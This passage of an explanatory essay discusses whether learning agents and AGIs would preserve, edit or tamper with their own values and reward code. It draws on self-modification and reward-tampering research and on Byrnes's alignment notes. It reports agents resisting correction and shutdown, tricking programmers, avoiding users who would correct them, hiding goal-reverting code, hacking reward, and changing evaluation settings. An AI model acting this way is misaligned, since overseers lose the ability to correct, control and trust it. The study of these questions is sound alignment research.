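| 2 | 0.82 | −0.18 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.76 | −0.24 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

After three feedings, the yard scores less than the 0.6 for work, so the agent stops going there. But only part of the drop in value went to feeding pigeons, and the rest went to the yard. If somebody takes the agent to a park, which has a value of 0, feeding pigeons there scores 0.76, so the agent starts feeding them again.

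Paskewitz and colleagues also suggest that negative values fade with time, which could explain why fear returns after a delay. If the yard's value drifted back to 0, the agent would start feeding pigeons there too, with no new reward. Paskewitz and colleagues chose their models' settings by hand and tried to reproduce only which group of animals would be more afraid, not by how much. So they showed that a simple learning rule can produce these effects, but not that animals learn this way.

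How an edit is made therefore matters. Overwriting a stored value erases it at that location, whereas training a desire away may only suppress it in the situations where the training happened. If the reward code corrects a planted desire without anyone's help, it too may only suppress the desire in the situations where the correction happened. Programmers might see the desire disappear in the laboratory and return after release.

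### Testing an artificial agent

An engineer could settle much of this by copying a trained agent several times, making the same edit to one learned value in each copy, and leaving the reward code unchanged. One copy would choose its own actions, another would help people under orders, and a third would only watch others help. In a fourth, the engineer would switch off the learning of desires. The engineer would need to read the learned value as well as watch the behaviour, because an agent ignores strangers whether its value for relief is 0 or has climbed back to 0.57.

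Recording the reward signal when somebody is relieved after the edit would also help. If the signal is still 1, the code detects relief independently of the edited part, and the old value can be relearned. If the signal has fallen along with the value, the code depends on the part that the editor changed. The engineer could then repeat the experiment, removing the desire by training instead of by changing the number, and test all the copies in unfamiliar places and after a delay.

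Byrnes's worry about shifting concepts needs a longer test. An engineer could switch off the learning of desires, teach the agent a great deal about the world, and check whether its old desires still applied to the same things. Running this test on a small agent in a simulated world could show whether this kind of drift happens at all, but not how an AGI would extend its idea of helpfulness to technologies not yet invented.

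## Which part would the agent itself choose to edit?

The changes discussed so far come from an outside editor. But an artificial agent might be able to read and rewrite its own source code, and could then decide whether to keep its sympathy. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that nearly any intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if later versions of it still pursue them. Researchers have since formalized this argument in theorems that hold for some kinds of agent but not others.

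### Three ways to judge a change of goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, modelled an agent that can replace its own utility function, the rule that scores what happens on a scale from 0 to 1. At each step the agent does something in the world and also chooses the utility function it will have next. It can keep the old one or pick any other. They compared three agents, which score a plan as follows:

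hedonistic score = E[ sum of γ^(k−t) × u_{k+1}(h_k) ]

ignorant score = E[ sum of γ^(k−t) × u_t(h_k) ]

realistic score = E′[ sum of γ^(k−t) × u_t(h_k) ]

The present step is t, and the sum runs over every step k from t onward. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later events count for less, and h_k is the history up to step k. The agent's present utility function is u_t, and u_{k+1} is the one it will have after step k. E averages over futures in which the agent keeps choosing as it does now, even after modifying itself. E′ averages over futures in which each change to the agent's utility function also changes its later choices.

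Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command setting its own utility to 1 whatever happens. The hedonistic agent types the command, because every future then gets the highest possible score. It loses interest in chess, and in the worst case cares only about surviving to enjoy its score. The ignorant agent assumes it will keep playing good chess either way, so it expects the command to make no difference to its score. It might type the command by accident, or damage itself in some other way. The realistic agent foresees that a version of itself that was happy with any move would lose games. It still wants to win, so it doesn't type the command.

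The small agent faces a similar choice if it can edit its own values. Suppose it expects 100 occasions to act, with a lost stranger nearby on 40 of them. It helps the 40 strangers, at a value of 1.0 each, and works on the other 60 occasions, at 0.6 each, for a total of 76 without discounting. It could instead set every value to 1, including the value of sitting idle, which is currently 0. Suppose it would then sit idle.

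| Agent | Score if it leaves its values alone | Score if it gives everything a value of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 76 | 100 |
| Ignorant | 76 | 76 |
| Realistic | 76 | 0 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every version it turns itself into will also choose optimally by the original utility function. Creating a version that would do worse after some possible observation would lower the agent's expected score, so the agent wouldn't create one. It may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to run faster.

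Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) had already proved the weaker result that an agent has no reason to replace its way of choosing with a new one. After any observation, the old way picks the highest-scoring action and further self-changes, including any the new way would pick, so the new way can't score strictly higher.

Hibbard assumes that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain. His conclusion that the agent would leave itself alone depends largely on this assumption, because an ignorant agent following the same rule would also leave itself alone, never seeing anything to gain. The realistic agent doesn't need the rule, since it makes only harmless changes however it settles ties.

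The theorem covers the utility function but not its inputs, so the chess agent might still tamper with the program that reports the score. It also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each change to itself would do. It is reassuring only if the original goals were good. A realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct its utility function. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned, the agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

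### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a similar choice in a small grid world. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its reward is

reward = D × (diamonds in the goal area) + R × (rocks in the goal area)

D and R are settings that can each be 1 or −1. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, but the settings start out reversed. The user corrects the settings if the agent visits the square where the user stands. A setting flips if the agent steps on the square that stores it.

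A standard reinforcement learning agent, which tries to maximize reward, flips D so that both settings are 1 and collects everything. Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that judge the future by their present settings. If such an agent foresees that a correction would change what it does later, it avoids the user and collects rocks. If it plans as though it will always have its present goal, it has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it ends up collecting diamonds.

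In the chess example, this lack of foresight could lead the agent to damage itself, but in the grid world it makes the agent easy to correct. Everitt and colleagues think the better design depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. An agent with foresight would protect a mistaken kind of sympathy just as well as a good one.

They also describe an agent that tries to maximise the reward function the user *intended*, and treats corrections as evidence of that intention. If it trusts the user, it goes to the user first. But it may ignore a correction it thinks contains no information, and it could be wrong about that if its designers gave it a poor model of user behaviour.

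### Which part is the utility function?

In the grid world, the utility function is a program that issues reward, and the agent runs it to score imagined futures. The utility function is therefore the equivalent of the reward code. If a brain-like agent worked the same way, it would protect its reward code as long as it had foresight.

But the small agent scores plans by multiplying the amount of relief in a thought by the learned value of relief, not by using its reward code. Its present utility function is therefore its value function, together with the concepts it scores. The reward code is more like the user in the grid world, who can change what the agent will want later but not what it wants now.

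This is different for an agent that has a separate predictor for each drive, which allows real-time steering. In that agent, the reward code's weights are part of the score of every thought, so its present utility function includes them. Whether an agent would defend its sympathy weight as an end in itself therefore depends on which design it has.

Hibbard proposes defining utility over a world model that the agent has to learn. The designers write a description, such as John Smith being healthy, and the agent looks for whatever in its model fits it. Hibbard accepts that the match may change as the agent keeps learning. So the agent could keep its utility function unchanged and still end up looking after someone other than John Smith.

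A brain-like agent could also come to resemble the hedonistic one. Byrnes points out in *The technical alignment problem* that if the value function learned to predict reward perfectly, a plan to hack the reward code and set reward to infinity would look very attractive to the agent. He therefore doesn't want perfect accuracy, even though he defines the value function as aligned with the reward code when it predicts reward correctly. He concludes that programmers should judge each update by whether it brings the agent closer to what they intended, since an update can make the value function more accurate but the agent worse.

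### The agent considers each edit

Byrnes describes how an AGI that wants to cure cancer might react when it sees a programmer opening a laptop to reprogram it. It thinks of allowing this, but then it won't cure cancer, so the thought gets a bad score and disappears. Then it thinks of tricking the programmer so that it can keep looking for a cure, and that thought gets a good score and stays. To react this way, the AGI needs only a desire about the future and an idea of what the programmer is about to do, not a drive for self-preservation.

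The small agent would reject an edit to its value function for the same reason. If it set the value of relief to 0, it would work on all 100 occasions, which by its present values is worth only 60 instead of 76. It would also refuse to narrow its concept of a person so that strangers counted only to degree 0.2. It would ignore the 40 strangers after that edit too, and by its present concept of a person, that would leave 40 people lost.

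The small agent also wouldn't edit itself to believe that everybody was already relieved, because it wants relief to happen and the belief alone wouldn't help anyone. Hibbard gives a similar example of an agent that can feed itself false observations, and whose utility depends on predicting how a feature of its environment will look one step later. On average, it predicts correctly seven times out of eight with true observations but only half the time with false ones, so it prefers true ones.

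But the agent can't judge ordinary learning this way. Hibbard notes that an agent can't evaluate a more accurate model by looking ahead with its existing one, because judged by the existing model, the better one's predictions would look like mistakes. It has to learn from what has already happened. So the agent might reject an edit that made rocks count as people, and still come to see rocks as people after reading a philosophy book. It could try to avoid such books, but only if it suspected in advance what they might do to it.

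Edits to the reward code are the hardest to predict. Suppose the agent with a single learned value considers deleting the rule that rewards relief. Without the rule, it would help five more strangers before its value for relief fell below the 0.6 for work, and then it would stop. The total would be 5 × 1.0 + 95 × 0.6 = 62, which is less than it expects from keeping the rule, so it keeps it. It does so only because the rule maintains its liking for relief, for example by bringing the value back up after an unlucky day of giving bad directions.

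Now suppose that the reward code also gives a reward of 3 for praise, and that the agent hasn't had any yet. Its value for praise would be 0.30 after one compliment, then 0.57, 0.81 and 1.03 after the next three. After three compliments it would rather seek praise than work, and after four it would rather seek praise than help a stranger. By its present values, time spent seeking praise is worth nothing. If it foresees this, it will delete the rule for praise, a social drive that is a crude version of approval reward, because it cares about people.

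The agent's choice depends on when it gets the editing tools. After four compliments, it values praise at 1.03 and would defend the rule it would have deleted earlier.

Switching off the learning of desires would protect the agent's care for people against every rule at once. The value of relief would stay at 1.0 permanently, so the agent could delete the rule for sympathy too, perhaps to save memory, without changing its behavior. Its reward code would then contain no social drives, but it would still help all 40 strangers because its values would remain in its value function.

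An agent with separate predictors couldn't do this so easily. Its care for people depends on the sympathy weight, so setting that weight to 0 would make it ignore the next stranger unless it first stored the weight somewhere else. Switching off learning is a drastic step even for the agent with a single value, because it would struggle to acquire new habits and its concepts could still change while its values stayed fixed. An agent that understood this might prefer to keep learning and edit only the rules it distrusted.

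A reader asked Byrnes whether an AGI would resist having its desires changed by real-time steering. The reader first thought that the AGI might know the change would defeat its aims but not feel this, much like Byrnes with cocaine. The reader then decided that this was wrong, because an AI that wants to win a video game will dodge a deadly attack even if it has never lost to one. It only has to care about winning and see that the attack would prevent it.

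The reader concluded that an AGI would try to prevent most changes to its reward function, but would gladly make those that helped it get what it already wants. Byrnes agreed that an AGI with preferences about the future would, other things being equal, want control of the steering.

All of this depends on the agent thinking of the relevant consequence. A brain-like agent scores whatever thought it is having, and the thought *I'll delete some unused reward rules* may not include the strangers it would later ignore. If that thought scores 0.7 and the thought of working scores 0.6, the agent deletes the rules. It would then behave like the ignorant agent, although it might have been realistic about an edit with more obvious effects. An agent's foresight is probably most likely to fail with this kind of edit, because the effects of deleting a reward rule are slow and indirect.

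### Wanting not to want something

The proof about realistic agents assumes that utility depends on what happens in the world and not on the changes the agent makes to itself. But people often have preferences about their own preferences, as when a smoker wants a cigarette and wishes they didn't.

Byrnes gives the example of an AGI that programmers want to obey the law. The AGI might value obeying the law, and it might separately value *being an agent that values obeying the law*. If it values obeying the law but dislikes having that value, it will want to change itself, perhaps by hacking into its own code. Even if its code is completely secure, it could try to influence credit assignment by choosing what to think about at the right moments. If the AGI doesn't care about the law but wishes that it did, the programmers would be happy for it to change itself.

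Byrnes expects an AGI's desires and its desires about those desires to agree by default. If an AGI wants to obey the law, the most obvious consequence of that desire is that it obeys the law, which it already wants. An agent that can reason about means and ends will therefore come to value the desire as well. Likewise, the small agent's desire to help strangers leads it to help them, so it will like being an agent that wants to help.

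People's preferences conflict in this way all the time, so something must interfere with the default. Byrnes thinks it almost always involves pride or shame about how others see us. Suppose the small agent's colleagues look down on anyone who is soft-hearted, and the agent has come to dislike the thought of being soft-hearted. Judged by its present values, erasing its care for people would lower its score from 76 to 60. It will erase the care if the shame of being soft-hearted takes more than those 16 points off its score.

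On this account, whether a brain-like AGI would have such conflicts depends largely on whether programmers give it something like approval reward. The resulting pride could give the AGI another reason to stay honest or kind, but it could also make the AGI want to remove a kind impulse that the people it admires find embarrassing.

### Changing goals to strike a better bargain

The proof also assumes that the world doesn't react to changes the agent makes to itself. Omohundro had already noticed an exception. An agent might make itself want revenge even when taking it would leave the agent worse off, then show this to an opponent, who would be less likely to attack. In the grid-world paper, Everitt and colleagues similarly point out that if others can see an agent's reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

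In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an AGI will usually change its goals only if it expects the change to serve its old goals better, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goals.

In one thought experiment, an AGI wants only to make paperclips. Once it is about as clever as a person, it realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It considers promising to look after them, but they would know that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it actually changes its goals, giving equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, because it expects to make more paperclips this way than if they shut it down. Later it adds the flourishing of humanity to its goals and makes its code easier to read so that people will believe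 the change. It no longer wants to turn everybody into paperclips when it becomes powerful enough to do so.

A change like this can also go badly for the original goal. In another of their examples, the paperclip maker allies itself with an AGI that makes thumbtacks, and both adopt a goal that is half paperclips and half thumbtacks. Then a powerful third AGI, which likes thumbtacks and hates paperclips, threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because under their new goal the extra thumbtacks make up for the lost paperclips. The paperclip maker now wants to get rid of paperclips, though each change looked good when it was made. Miller and colleagues suggest that it should have made the first change on the condition that no later one would leave it worse off by its original goal. But its allies would trust it less if the original goal kept such influence.

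The small agent could face a milder version of this. Suppose its operator will switch it off unless it raises its value for work enough to ignore half of the strangers. By its present values, being switched off is worth 0 and the compromise is worth 20 × 1.0 + 80 × 0.6 = 68. It would therefore accept, giving up some of its sympathy so that it could still help some people.

Other people could probably read a brain-like agent's reward code far more easily than its value function. An agent that wanted to look trustworthy might therefore add a generous rule to its reward code and switch off the learning that would have let the rule change its desires. Its partners would see a real edit that had no effect on what the agent wanted. Partners who knew how the agent worked would ask about its learned values and whether it was still learning. Miller and colleagues worry about a related trick, in which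 an AGI really changes its goals but hides a program that will later change them back.

Bargaining gives an agent no reason to change if nobody else is strong enough to matter to it. This makes the exception least useful for the case that worries Byrnes most, a single AGI far more powerful than everybody else. At the other extreme, Miller and colleagues argue that many AGIs competing to survive might each give up nearly all of their original goals, because any that kept more would lose out. That argument holds only if they all have the same technology and cannot agree on limits.

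### Whether Byrnes's plans would survive

In a footnote to his 2026 *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes accepts that an AGI could eventually undo its designers' decisions by editing itself or building successors. He thinks all of his proposed plans would be "reflectively stable, if they work at all", meaning that an AGI that thought about its own motives would choose to keep them. But he adds that he may be missing something and hasn't thought about it very carefully.

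The theorems give him some support. If a plan works, it produces an agent that cares about people, and an agent with foresight would want to go on caring. But the theorems don't imply that the agent would keep the reward code that produced the care, which is the part Byrnes wants programmers to work on hardest. An AGI that built a successor would have to choose the successor's reward code, and it might pick rules very different from its own if it expected them to produce the same care more reliably.

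Byrnes's plans also include approval reward, which he says is the usual source of desires that people wish they didn't have. He describes another weak point during training. Early on, the AGI has bad motives but isn't competent enough to protect them from further learning. By the time it is, it needs to understand and endorse the process that is changing its goals. Byrnes calls this transition terrifying, and doesn't think it realistic to make it impossible for a clever, determined AGI to interfere with that process.

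According to OpenAI, some of its language-model agents changed evaluation settings in 2026. This is weak evidence about which of its own parts a brain-like AGI would edit, because the settings were outside the agents. Language models also get most of their abilities from imitating text, as Byrnes argues, rather than from a value function trained by reward.
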